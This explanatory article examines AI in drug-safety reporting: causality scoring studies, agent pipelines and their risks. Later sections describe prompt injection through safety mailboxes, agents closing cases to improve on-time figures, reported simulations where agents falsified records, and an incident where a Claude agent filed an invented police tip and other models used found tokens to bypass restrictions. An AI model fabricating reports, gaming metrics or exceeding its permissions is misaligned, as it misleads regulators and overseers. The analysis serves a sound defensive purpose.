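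In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, Al-Faruque (2026) quotes former FDA official Peter Pitts, who considers it dangerous to release raw data before agency staff have vetted it. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that it is unclear how anyone will assess the reports' credibility. Both concerns are fair, but the quarterly data also contained unverified reports, and the old delay mainly gave companies time to correct their errors. Faster release lets outside researchers notice a real problem months sooner.

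Morgan Lewis expects more questions from patients, advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, and advises companies to monitor how their products appear in AEMS. The firm adds that the way FDA turns reports into database entries may affect what the public sees. FDA lists AI tools for redaction and digitisation among the system's features. A company that finds a wrong entry should therefore compare it with the file it sent before assuming its own software caused the error.

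### Reporting everything to be safe

A company worried about the 60 missed cases could have its software treat every doubtful case as serious and unexpected. Companies have an incentive to do this because the law punishes missing reports far more clearly than unnecessary ones. The rules even require them to treat a case as unexpected when its expectedness is in doubt. Most of the language models that Han and colleagues tested also answered "reportable" in the majority of unclear cases, and the team warns that so many false alarms would overwhelm hospital safety managers.

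In the extreme case, the company with 10,000 reports would send all of them as serious, though only three in ten would be serious. It would also create more work for itself, because US law requires prompt investigation of every 15-day case. It would have to send follow-up questions about mild headaches to thousands of nurses and patients.

Regulators cannot easily undo inflated seriousness ratings. In Sweden, an event reported as serious keeps that label, and Bergman and colleagues believe that such labels confuse the models trained on them. Over-reporting by current software could therefore make future classifiers worse. It can also lead the regulator, rather than the company, to miss a serious case. If a short-staffed agency responds by reading only the reports with the highest scores, the report of the woman's jaundice may arrive on time but wait behind headaches that a program marked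 as serious.

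## Judging whether the drug caused the event

Whoever assesses the report on the woman's jaundice has to judge whether the new drug caused it. The company must send the report to the regulator either way, because the nurse reported the case unprompted. In clinical trials and organised patient programmes, the same judgement can determine whether the regulator receives a case.

A single case rarely establishes whether a drug caused an event, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient without the drug. Assessors therefore rely on clues such as the timing of the event, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug.

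### Expert judgement and the WHO-UMC categories

In the simplest method, called global introspection, an experienced clinician reads the whole case and forms an opinion. According to *Trust but Verify*, an account of FDA's experience with AI in drug safety, case reports are still assessed mainly this way. FDA reviewers also compare similar cases with each other and with outside information, such as the drug's label and known pharmacology. An expert can consider an unusual detail that no checklist mentions, but a second expert may not be able to retrace the reasoning.

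The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, gives experts a common set of answers.

| Category | What it roughly means |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back on restarting |
| Probable/likely | The timing fits, the patient improved after stopping, and other causes are unlikely |
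| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing fits poorly, and something else offers a plausible explanation |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data and expects to get it |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The woman's jaundice counts as "possible" because the antibiotic could also have caused it. Assessors using the system decide for themselves what makes a good fit in timing or a likely alternative cause, so two careful people can still choose different categories.

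### Scoring the jaundice on the Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces the overall opinion with ten questions. Each answer earns a fixed number of points.

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | The woman's jaundice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
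| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find the drug at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
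| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 is "probable", 1 to 4 is "possible", and 0 or less is "doubtful". The woman's total is 3, so the new drug is a "possible" cause.

If the extraction software dropped the antibiotic from the record, an assessor who saw no other explanation would answer "no" to Question 5 and give +2 instead of −1. The patient's total would rise to 6, making her reaction "probable". No other question could have raised her score as much.

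Software can make a similar mistake even when it leaves out no information. If the nurse had never mentioned any other medicines or illnesses, the correct answer to Question 5 would be "unknown", for a total of 4. An agent that took her silence to mean there were no other causes would again reach 6. Lopez and colleagues, whose four-agent system helps with this scale, warn their human assessors against that inference.

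Missing information also limits the maximum score. Reports rarely record whether the patient had restarted the drug, received a placebo, had a drug level measured, changed dose or reacted before. Without those five answers, the highest possible total is 7, which is too low for a rating of "definite".

### How often experts disagree

A raw percentage of matching answers can flatter two assessors. If both call most cases "possible", they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

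κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two assessors would match if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. Suppose both call 80% of cases "possible" and 20% "probable". They would match by chance in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually match in 84%, kappa is 0.5, because they exceeded chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Related versions cover more than two assessors.

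Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused an event. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used the Naranjo scale to assess 40 suspected reactions from a study of children admitted to hospital. Pairs of investigators chose the same category in 43% to 93% of cases, and the overall kappa was 0.45.

The investigators then assessed the same 40 cases with a new tool developed in Liverpool. The share of their assessments rated "definite" rose from 3% under the Naranjo scale to 45% under the new tool. The patients and assessors were the same, so a company's choice of method can affect the result as much as the facts of the case do.

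Experts can disagree far more when they don't share a procedure. In a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues, five senior experts assessed 31 drug-event pairs, and their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.05). *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experts' agreement was also close to chance (0.12) when they looked for causes other than the drug, the subject of Naranjo's Question 5.

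Experts can agree more closely after practising together. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts use the WHO-UMC categories. In a first practice round, the experts missed the team's targets, which included a kappa of at least 0.50. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.641 in a second round and 0.762 in the main study. The discussions made their judgments more alike, which is useful for a company that wants consistent files, but not necessarily more accurate.

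### From statistical models to language models

Causality assessment is one of the eight worked examples in the CIOMS report on AI, and attempts to automate it predate today's language models. One earlier approach is the Bayesian network, which links factors in a diagram and uses the evidence in a case to calculate how probable a cause is. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review and practical experience* covers a network whose structure experts defined, which makes it easier to inspect how the network reaches a result. *InferBERT* used a language model to look for causal factors across many US reports, including reports of liver failure. A pattern across thousands of patients can show that a drug harms the liver, but it can't establish whether the drug or the antibiotic harmed this woman's liver.

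General-purpose chatbots did badly at first. Abate and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply a WHO algorithm to 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Median agreement with experts on individual questions was 71% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Gemini. GPT-3.5's overall adherence to the algorithm was only 34%. An assessment has several steps, and one wrong answer can change the conclusion. Gemini also gave noticeably different answers when asked again.

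*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, May 2026) tested small open models trained on medical text. With the Naranjo scale, the best one matched two human experts' final category in 63.3% of 150 reports, but matched their exact score in only 36 reports. When the same model used a WHO algorithm instead, agreement fell to 23.3%. The paper calls this method WHO-UMC, but the steps it describes belong to WHO's algorithm for reactions to vaccines, which may not suit reports mostly about drugs.

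The 63.3% is less impressive than it seems, because the experts rated most of the reports "possible" and a program that always gave that answer would have been right more than half the time. The models also handled missing information badly, tending to give a confident yes or no where the experts answered "unknown".

The two human experts agreed on every question in all 150 reports, under both methods. Heckmann and colleagues treat this agreement as a clear ceiling for judging the models. But assessors in other studies often disagreed, so perfect agreement on more than a thousand answers probably reflects shared rules or very sparse reports, and is weak evidence that the answers were right.

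### Tuning the model to match the experts

A second study from the same group, in July 2026, used a much stronger general model, GPT-5.2, and varied its temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Three master's students and a physician at the drug company Novo Nordisk provided the reference answers for 723 reports and settled disagreements by discussion.

On 100 of those reports, GPT-5.2 at temperature zero matched the human category 45% of the time. Selecting a temperature separately for each report raised agreement to 72%. A company could not reproduce this improvement on new cases, because the search for the best temperature scored the model's answers by how closely they matched the human ones. For the nurse's email, there would be no human answer to compare against until someone had already assessed the case.

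No single temperature was better across the reports. The gain also depended on how Heckmann and colleagues scored a match, since another scoring formula raised agreement to only 64%. The published percentages imply that the human assessors called 65 of the 100 reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful". Answering "possible" every time would have given 65% agreement, well above the untuned model and not far below the tuned one.

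The assessors scored Question 2, which asks whether the reaction came after the drug, as unknown in 99% of the 723 reports because the reports did not give treatment dates. GPT-5.2 often gave +2 anyway, inferring the order from context. That inference may usually be correct, since people rarely suspect a drug they had not yet taken. But someone reading the score would take the two points as evidence from the report when they rest on an assumption, and two points can be enough to raise the rating from "possible" to "probable".

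### The trouble with "possible"

Ha and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 models on 337 drug-event pairs from 55 US reports, many of which listed several drugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed best. It chose the experts' category 80.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.640. GPT-5.4, though newer, reached a kappa of 0.495.

These reports were unusually complete, because the team chose only those with clear start and end dates for every drug. Even so, across five runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified only 28% of the pairs rated "possible", the category that fits the woman's jaundice. It rated 41% of them "unlikely" and 32% "probable".

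Ha and colleagues suggest using such models for a first sort and having experts carefully review the cases labelled "possible". But if the model labels only 28% of the truly "possible" cases correctly, as in their own results, the other 72% would miss that review. The model would most likely label the woman's case "unlikely", and the antibiotic would be accepted as the explanation. An expert would also need to review cases in the neighbouring categories, which would remove much of the work saved by the first sort.

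### MARCA: four agents and a human scorer

Some developers want agents to investigate causes with much less help. *Autonomous Causal Inference Using Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that would propose biological explanations for a statistical signal, search medical literature, genomic databases and other sources, and write a dossier for human experts. The paper presents a design but no test results.

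Lopez and colleagues tested a more modest system, which they call MARCA. For each pair of a drug and an event, it works as follows:

1. A literature agent retrieves up to three articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and summarises how the drug works and whether it might cause the event.
2. A label agent checks whether the drug's US label lists the event, which helps with Question 1.
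3. An evidence agent classifies the event as a sign, which others can observe or measure, or a symptom, which only the patient feels. This helps with Question 10.
4. A clinical agent reads the case details and the literature summary, then writes a report on timing, biological plausibility, other causes and the effect of stopping or restarting the drug.

Gemini 2.5 Pro runs the first and last agents, and DeepSeek-V3.2 runs the other two. A junior human assessor then reads the agents' output and assigns the Naranjo scores. For comparison, a junior assessor scored the same cases without the agents, and a senior expert reviewed those scores to produce the reference answers.

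The test covered 215 US reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs. The MARCA-assisted category matched the reference for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587.

| Reference category | Pairs | Assisted: doubtful | Assisted: possible | Assisted: probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 867 | 765 | 100 | 2 |
| Possible | 685 | 195 | 470 | 20 |
| Probable | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

This is better than always guessing the most common category, which would have matched 55.5% of pairs. But nearly all the pairs were "doubtful" or "possible". Only ten were "probable" and none were "definite", so the study provides little evidence about these stronger categories.

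The most common error was downgrading a "possible" case to "doubtful", which happened in 195 of 685 pairs (28%). In a spontaneous report, this error would make the drug look safer to readers. In a trial, a company that took "doubtful" to mean no reasonable possibility of a causal link could wrongly decide not to report the case.

### Why 96.8% agreement can mean very little

Lopez and colleagues also compared the answers question by question. Question 1, which the label agent mainly handled, is left out here.

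| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing | 96.8% | 0.491 |
| 3. Improvement after stopping | 100% | 1.000 |
| 5. Other causes | 85.4% | 0.269 |
| 10. Objective evidence | 96.8% | 0.922 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 100% | Cannot be calculated |

In the last row, both sets of answers were zero for every pair because the reports did not contain the information, so the perfect results are not evidence of skill.

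Questions 2 and 10 have the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. Nearly all the answers to Question 2 were zero because the reports rarely gave treatment dates. Two assessors who give zero that often will match about 93.7% of the time by chance, so their agreement can exceed chance by at most 6.3 percentage points. With the MARCA-assisted scores, agreement exceeded chance by 3.1 points, about half of that maximum, so kappa is 0.491.

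The average scores suggest that the reference gave +2, meaning the reaction followed the drug, to only about 30 of the 1,562 pairs. Answering "unknown" for every pair would have matched the reference about 98% of the time, more often than MARCA did. With the agents' help, the assessor gave +2 to roughly 70 pairs, and 44 pairs scored higher than in the reference, so most of the assisted +2 scores did not match it. A vendor could truthfully advertise 96.8% accuracy on timing without disclosing these mismatches or the higher accuracy of always answering "unknown".

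### Question 5 matters most and had the lowest kappa

The lowest kappa, 0.269, was for the question that decides whether the woman's jaundice is "possible" or "probable". Chance alone would produce about 80% agreement on this question. Before the study, the team had set a target of more than 60%, so MARCA could have met it while doing worse than chance.

The assisted score differed from the reference score for 228 pairs. The published averages imply that nearly all of these differences were three points, between −1 and +2. The assisted score was lower in 205 of the pairs, meaning that the assessor using MARCA accepted another explanation where the reference had ruled one out.

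The agents may have found real alternatives that the human reviewers overlooked. They may also have accepted any other medicine or illness as a sufficient explanation, which is easy to do because most patients have at least one. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which of these happened. The second possibility is dangerous for a new drug because the first people it harms will often be ill and taking several medicines.

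In the July study, GPT-5.2 worked alone and had a similarly low kappa of 0.180 on Question 5. Splitting the work among four agents did not solve the problem, though the two studies can't be compared directly because they used different cases and models.

### What the MARCA test leaves open

The results come from a person working with agents. Lopez and colleagues appear to have used the same junior assessor for both sets of scores. If so, some of the agreement may reflect that person's habits. A test of autonomous scoring would require recording the agents' scores before anyone edited them and comparing them with reference scores from independent experts.

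The cases were also simpler than the nurse's email. Software built each narrative from database fields using a template, so neither the agents nor the assessors saw the reporter's own account. To reduce computing costs, the system cut the case details it gave the models to 1,400 characters, or perhaps 230 words. A long hospital letter that mentions the antibiotic on its second page would not fit. The single report that supplied nearly a quarter of the pairs also strongly affects every percentage.

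The team also tested whether the model improved if it could consult similar cases that experts had already scored. Agreement rose from 65% to 83.3% on Question 5 and from 18.3% to 100% on Question 10. However, the team tested only 60 pairs, all chosen because the model's first answer to at least one question was wrong. A second attempt would probably correct some of those errors even if the scored cases didn't help. The scored cases came from the same 215 reports, although the system never used examples from the report it was assessing. Lopez and colleagues could not trace the improved scores back to the original model runs and call for a new test.

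Both of MARCA's models are well behind the best available in late 2026. Newer models may be better at weighing alternative causes, and they can process more than 1,400 characters, but they cannot recover a treatment date that the reporter left out.

### Consistency, speed and the missing right answer

The case for using AI here is stronger than these error rates suggest, because human assessment is slow and inconsistent. Every model response in Ha and colleagues' study arrived within two minutes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same cases five times, the kappa for agreement among its answers was 0.915, compared with 0.762 among the three experts. A company that receives similar cases in Tokyo and Chicago could reasonably value that consistency.

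That comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, though. Running one model five times is like asking one physician to reread a file, while the 0.762 measures agreement among different people. A fairer comparison would test how often each expert repeats their own earlier answer, or how often different models agree. Consistency also doesn't show accuracy, since a model that always named the antibiotic as the cause would be perfectly consistent.

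Heckmann and colleagues argue in the July study that a model cannot be expected to match one panel of experts when experts disagree with each other. They suggest letting software handle clear cases and sending ambiguous ones to people. They are right that 100% agreement is unrealistic. But disagreement among experts also weakens every favourable result in these studies, because a model can match a panel that is wrong.

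This can happen with Question 10. In the July study, GPT-5.2 had instructions to assume that someone had properly examined any visible or measurable sign, even if the report did not say so. The human assessors gave a point for such signs, but in 247 reports GPT-5.2 did not, and the study counted each one as a disagreement. Yet a model that gives no point when the report mentions no test is arguably following the original Naranjo question more closely than the assessors were.

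MARCA's evidence agent avoids this disagreement by classifying the name of the event without looking at the patient's test results. It would count "jaundice" as objective evidence whether or not anyone had measured the woman's bilirubin, the pigment that turns the skin yellow. In the reference, about 72% of pairs also got a point, although the case template had no field for test results, so the human reviewers probably used much the same shortcut. If so, the kappa of 0.922 mostly shows that people and software applied the same rule.

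Without knowing the true cause, a company can still check whether the report gives the date the woman started the drug, whether the agent's assessment includes the antibiotic, and whether a cited article exists and describes the same reaction. GPT-5.2's unsupported points for timing would fail such a check even if the drug did cause the event. Deciding how much weight the antibiotic deserves still takes judgement, and none of these studies shows that software can make that judgement reliably.

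Testing that judgement would require cases with a more dependable answer. Reactions that returned when the patient restarted the drug come closest, although those can also be coincidences. Ha and colleagues included only five pairs that their experts rated "certain". Gemini 2.5 Flash rated these pairs "certain" in 23 of 25 attempts, but about three in ten of its "certain" ratings were wrong. A much larger test is feasible, since the team found 6,228 US cases from 2024 with evidence that a reaction had returned when the patient restarted the drug. The testers would have to remove that evidence before giving the cases to a model, because it would reveal the answer.

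## What changes when one agent runs the whole process

Most published tests of AI in pharmacovigilance measure one step at a time, with a person receiving the output. An agent that runs the whole process works from the results of its own earlier steps, and it can send a report to a regulator before anyone has read it.

### How an agent pipeline works

A product that vendors sell as one agent is usually several agents, with a program called an orchestrator passing work between them. According to Venugopal in *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance*, developers divide the work because a single language model tends to answer a complex request in one step, without breaking it into parts or checking the result. In a divided system, each agent has a narrow role with its own instructions and data.

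With the nurse's email, a pipeline might work like this:

1. The orchestrator detects a new message and opens a case file.
2. An intake agent reads the email, classifies it as a safety report and fills in the fields.
3. A coding agent searches MedDRA and picks "jaundice".
4. A matching agent searches the safety database for other reports on the same woman.
5. An assessment agent checks the label and marks the case as serious and unexpected.
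6. A writing agent drafts the narrative and some questions for the nurse, and the system sends the report through the regulator's gateway.

The agents do all this through tools, which are programs that search a database or send an email, for example. A language model only produces text, which has no effect outside the system until a tool acts on it. Permissions on the tools therefore limit an agent more reliably than instructions to the model. An agent told not to delete mail might still delete it, unless its account lacks permission to do so.

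The system also needs memory. The case file holds what the agents have found out about this woman. Some systems also keep a memory of past cases and corrections. This can make their work more consistent, but it can also carry an old mistake or another patient's details into her case.

Designs differ most in the orchestrator. If it is a conventional program that runs the same steps in the same order, a tester can list every route a case might take. If it is a language model, it can repeat, reorder or skip steps, which helps with unusual cases. But a finished record may then look normal even though the duplicate search never ran.

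### What companies have deployed

The most detailed recent company account comes from GSK. Mills (2026) reports it in *Seeking Value*, part of a Newsweek video series presented by Cognizant, the technology firm that works with GSK to automate its handling of safety reports. Getting a report to the right specialist at GSK can take hours, because information arrives by email, paper mail and fax, and staff may enter the same details several times. GSK already uses AI and conventional software to classify, prioritize and route incoming reports.

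A much larger system is still at the planning stage. Cognizant's Mohammad Haque estimates that about 40 specialised agents could eventually cover the work from intake to inspections. Some would prepare regulated decisions, which could not go ahead until a qualified professional acted. Others would run defined workflows while employees set thresholds and monitored the results. Specialists would continue to make medical decisions.

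Cognizant's targets include halving case processing time and reaching more than 90% consistency in quality control. Lisa-Ann Chiriseri, who directs GSK's drug safety applications, told Mills that early results had given her confidence, but the article includes no error rates. The consistency target is also a weak safeguard, because a checker could meet it while missing the same mistake every time.

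Other projects are narrower or at an earlier stage. *From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer and Majlatow, 2025) describes research at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence on agents that support drug safety experts by combining reports with a database of linked medical facts.

| Organisation | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer France | Drafts follow-up letters, which an officer edits | In use |
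| An IQVIA customer | Transcribes phone calls and flags possible adverse events for reviewers | In use |
| GSK | Classifies, prioritises and routes incoming reports | In use |
| GSK and Cognizant | About 40 agents would cover the whole process | Planned |
| Evidence Prime | Finds suspected drugs in journal articles | Research test |
| German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Supports drug safety experts with medical knowledge | Early research |

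The eight worked examples from CIOMS also cover separate tasks, such as translation and duplicate detection. None of these organisations appears to have published error rates for an agent that handles cases from receipt to submission to the regulator. The argument for caution is therefore based on how such systems work, errors that researchers have measured at single steps, and incidents outside pharmacovigilance.

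### Errors that pass from step to step

Suppose each of the six steps handles 98% of cases correctly. If the errors are independent, 88.6% of cases will be correct throughout (0.98^6), and about 1,140 out of 10,000 will contain at least one error. The 98% figure is generous, since the label agent Lopez and colleagues tested fell well short of it.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. A single blurred fax can cause mistakes in extraction, coding and matching. Suppose one report in ten is difficult and each step handles 84.5% of those correctly, compared with 99.5% of the rest. Each step's average accuracy is still 98%, but the number of faulty cases falls to about 900, and 70% of them come from the difficult reports. If a company can recognise difficult documents, such as scans, translations and articles about several patients, in advance, it can send them to people.

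The share of fully correct cases is higher when errors cluster in the same cases. If each step is right 98% of the time, that share can range from 88%, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 98%, if the errors at every step fall in the same cases.

Errors that pass from step to step are harder for a reviewer to notice. If only the coding agent makes a mistake, the record is inconsistent: one field contains "liver failure" while the narrative describes jaundice. If the intake agent writes "liver failure" and every later agent works from that, the code, the label check and the narrative are all consistent. A reviewer would have to go back to the nurse's email to find the error.

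Testing each agent separately can hide errors that pass from one agent to the next. If testers always give the assessment agent a correct record, they don't learn how it handles an incorrect one. A better test runs the original emails through the whole process and compares the finished reports with them.

### Guesses that become facts

The nurse did not say when the woman took her last dose of the antibiotic. Suppose the intake agent fills the empty date field with 1 March, about three months before the jaundice appeared. The assessment agent then rules out the antibiotic because the interval is too long, which raises the woman's Naranjo score from 3 to 6 and makes the new drug a "probable" cause. The writing agent includes the guess in her medical history, stating that she finished the antibiotic three months earlier.

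Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, raises the same concern about agents in drug research, where a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision. GPT-5.2 gave such wrong answers in a study of causality assessment, often awarding points for timing when reports gave no treatment dates. The researchers could compare those points with human scores, but in a pipeline the next agent would receive only a number.

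Developers can reduce the risk by storing the origin of each fact with the fact. The antibiotic date could carry the label "not stated", "inferred" or "quoted", with the quotation attached. An ordinary program could then stop any later step from using an inferred date to rule out another cause. A model assigns the labels, so they can be wrong as well, but software can at least check that a quotation appears in the email.

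### Checkers with the same blind spots

Many designs add an agent that checks the others, which Venugopal treats as an advantage over using a single model. The checker helps only if it catches the mistakes the other agents make.

Suppose the intake agent makes errors in 200 cases. A checker that catches 90% of them would leave 20, but one that runs on the same model and catches only 40% would leave 120. These rates are invented, but there is good reason to expect a checker on the same model to catch fewer errors. If a model reads "she's home again after three nights on 4B" and fails to recognise a hospital stay, a second copy of it will probably fail for the same reason.

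Using a model from another company to check the agent's work may help less than a buyer expects. In Han and colleagues' test on hospital incidents, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's MedGemma both answered "reportable" in most of the cases where the correct answer was "uncertain". If one had checked the other, it would usually have approved the mistake.

A checker given only the finished record can find contradictions but not omissions, and one given the first agent's reasoning may follow the same argument. A stronger arrangement is to have the checker extract the key facts afresh from the original email, so that a conventional program can compare the two sets of answers. The company should then measure how many real past errors the checker catches, because errors that testers invent are often more obvious than the ones a model makes.

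### Messages that the agent treats as instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the nurse's email as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it can treat words in an incoming message as instructions. Engineers call it prompt injection when someone exploits this deliberately.

Safety mailboxes are exposed to it because a company cannot block unknown senders, any of whom may be a patient or nurse with a valid report. Agents that search journals or websites face the same risk from the pages they read.

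The sender doesn't have to intend harm. A nurse might write "please disregard my last email" because it gave the wrong dose. An agent might close the case, whereas a person would correct the dose in the report.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only fill in a form might produce a bad record, but one that can also search the safety database and send email might disclose other patients' data. The agent that reads outside messages should therefore not be able to send, delete or submit anything. It should pass on only fixed fields, such as dates and drug names, although those fields can still contain misleading text.

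Deliberately false reports are a separate problem. Someone who wants to harm a product can use a language model to write hundreds of them, each with a different patient and different wording, and duplicate detection would not connect them. People could invent reports before AI, but writing that many convincing ones took time.

### Closing cases to clear the backlog

An agent meant to reduce the backlog can easily do so by closing cases that should be submitted. A case leaves the queue when the company submits it, but also when the agent marks it as a duplicate, a product question or an invalid report, and once closed it can no longer become late.

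An agent that wrongly closes late cases as invalid loses real reports but improves the company's main performance figure, the share of cases submitted on time. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases and submits 200 of them late, so 98% are on time. If the agent instead wrongly closes 100 of those 200, the company loses 100 real reports, but only 100 of the remaining 9,900 cases are late and the on-time rate rises to 99%.

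This can happen without anything like intent. Developers may adjust the instructions several times and keep whichever version clears cases fastest, unaware that it does so by rejecting the difficult ones. There is also some evidence that models actively falsify records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes simulated deployments on its Alignment Science Blog in which agents altered records or mislabelled transcripts. Those simulations did not involve drug safety or reporting deadlines, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in a safety mailbox.

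Cognizant's target of halving processing time could be distorted in the same way if wrongly closed cases counted as processed. Haque told Mills that the share of work done by software is a poor measure and that the companies should measure outcomes, above all time. Time is a better measure, but it has to include the cases that never reached a regulator. A company could count closures by reason every week and have someone reopen a random sample for each reason. It would then see a jump in "invalid" cases within days of a change to the instructions.

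### Follow-up questions

The company needs more information from the nurse, and an agent could ask for it within minutes of her email, while she still remembers the patient and has the notes to hand.

The wording of a follow-up question can influence the reporter's answer. A reporter who is asked "Did the jaundice clear up because she stopped the drug?" may just say yes, while one who is asked "What happened after she stopped the drug?" may mention that the patient also finished an antibiotic that week. An agent that has already marked the drug as the likely cause may ask the first kind of question and then treat the reply as evidence for its earlier judgement.

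Follow-up can also disclose private information. Suppose the woman's daughter phones the company, and a hospital doctor separately reports that the woman drinks heavily. If the system merges the reports and asks the daughter to confirm the drinking, it reveals what the doctor said in confidence. Merging reports about two different patients would be worse, because the daughter would receive details about a stranger.

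Patients will also ask questions. Someone who reports yellowing eyes may ask whether to take tonight's tablet. An agent built to collect data might ignore the question or give medical advice that nobody has approved.

At Bayer France, an officer reads each letter before it goes out. An agent that writes to people directly needs other limits. Approved, neutral questions would prevent most leading wording, and the system could restrict each letter to facts the recipient had already supplied. Any question about treatment, or any sign that the patient is in immediate danger, should go straight to a qualified person.

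### Updates and outages

Many companies will rent a model that another firm runs. When that firm updates or retires it, the same instructions can produce different results. In Han and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-5.5 recognised unclear cases far more often than GPT-5 did.

That update would have been an improvement, but the next one could make things worse. Even an improvement can disrupt a pipeline, because a later step built for "yes" or "no" may be unable to handle "uncertain".

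A company can ask its supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice before that version is retired. Before switching, it can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases, including incomplete and ambiguous ones, and have people examine every difference. It needs to repeat the test after changing an agent's instructions, a dictionary or a tool, since any of these changes can alter the results as much as a new model can.

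Outages matter because reporting deadlines still apply while the agent is down. A company that receives 10,000 reports a year would get about 82 during a three-day outage. Judging by the GPT-4 trial that CIOMS reported, processing a case by hand takes about 51 minutes. Clearing 82 cases would therefore take about 70 hours, which a small team could do within the 15-day deadline. A two-week outage would leave roughly 380 cases and 330 hours of work, with the oldest serious cases due almost at once. Clinical trial reports with a seven-day deadline would already be late.

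A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one. If the mailbox tool stops working and returns an empty list, the agent may record that there are no new messages. Everything looks normal until someone compares the number of emails the server received with the number of cases the system opened.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false report with a public authority. Anthropic, the model's developer, disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

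The model was asked to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form.

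The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The website contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who learned of it in October, called the delay "unacceptable".

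Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a second case that is in one way closer to drug safety, because a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In other cases, models found access tokens or software flaws and used them to get around restrictions. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

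The murder tip shows that an agent with a gap in its instructions can invent plausible details and send them to an authority, and that months can pass before anyone notices. A drug company's agent could have the same gap if its instructions forbid false reports but don't cover what to do when a required field is empty.

A safety agent differs in important ways from the model in Philadelphia, which had to make up tasks, whereas a safety agent starts from a real message and has to stay close to it. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, well behind the best ones. The incident doesn't provide a failure rate either. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it reviewed.

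However, a false case report would probably do more harm than the tip did. The tip was anonymous, and a spam filter stopped it. A known company sends a case report through an official channel in the correct format, and the regulator's system accepts it if the fields are valid. FDA may then publish it within a day.

In this episode, Anthropic's model was on the live internet during an automated test, and the company has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A drug company testing an agent should connect it to a copy of its database and a dummy gateway, so that a report about an invented patient cannot reach a regulator. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new blocking software stopped all the described cases when the company tested it on them. That check is necessary, but it covered only cases the developers already knew about.

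### Limiting what the agent can do

Most of these failures become less harmful if the agent has fewer powers. The table gives one possible set of permissions.

| Tool | The agent can | The agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read and label messages | Delete messages |
| Safety database | Create drafts and propose links between duplicates | Overwrite or merge existing records |
| Outgoing email | Draft approved questions to the person who reported the case | Write to anyone else |
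| Regulator's gateway | Put a finished report in a queue | Send, amend or withdraw a report |

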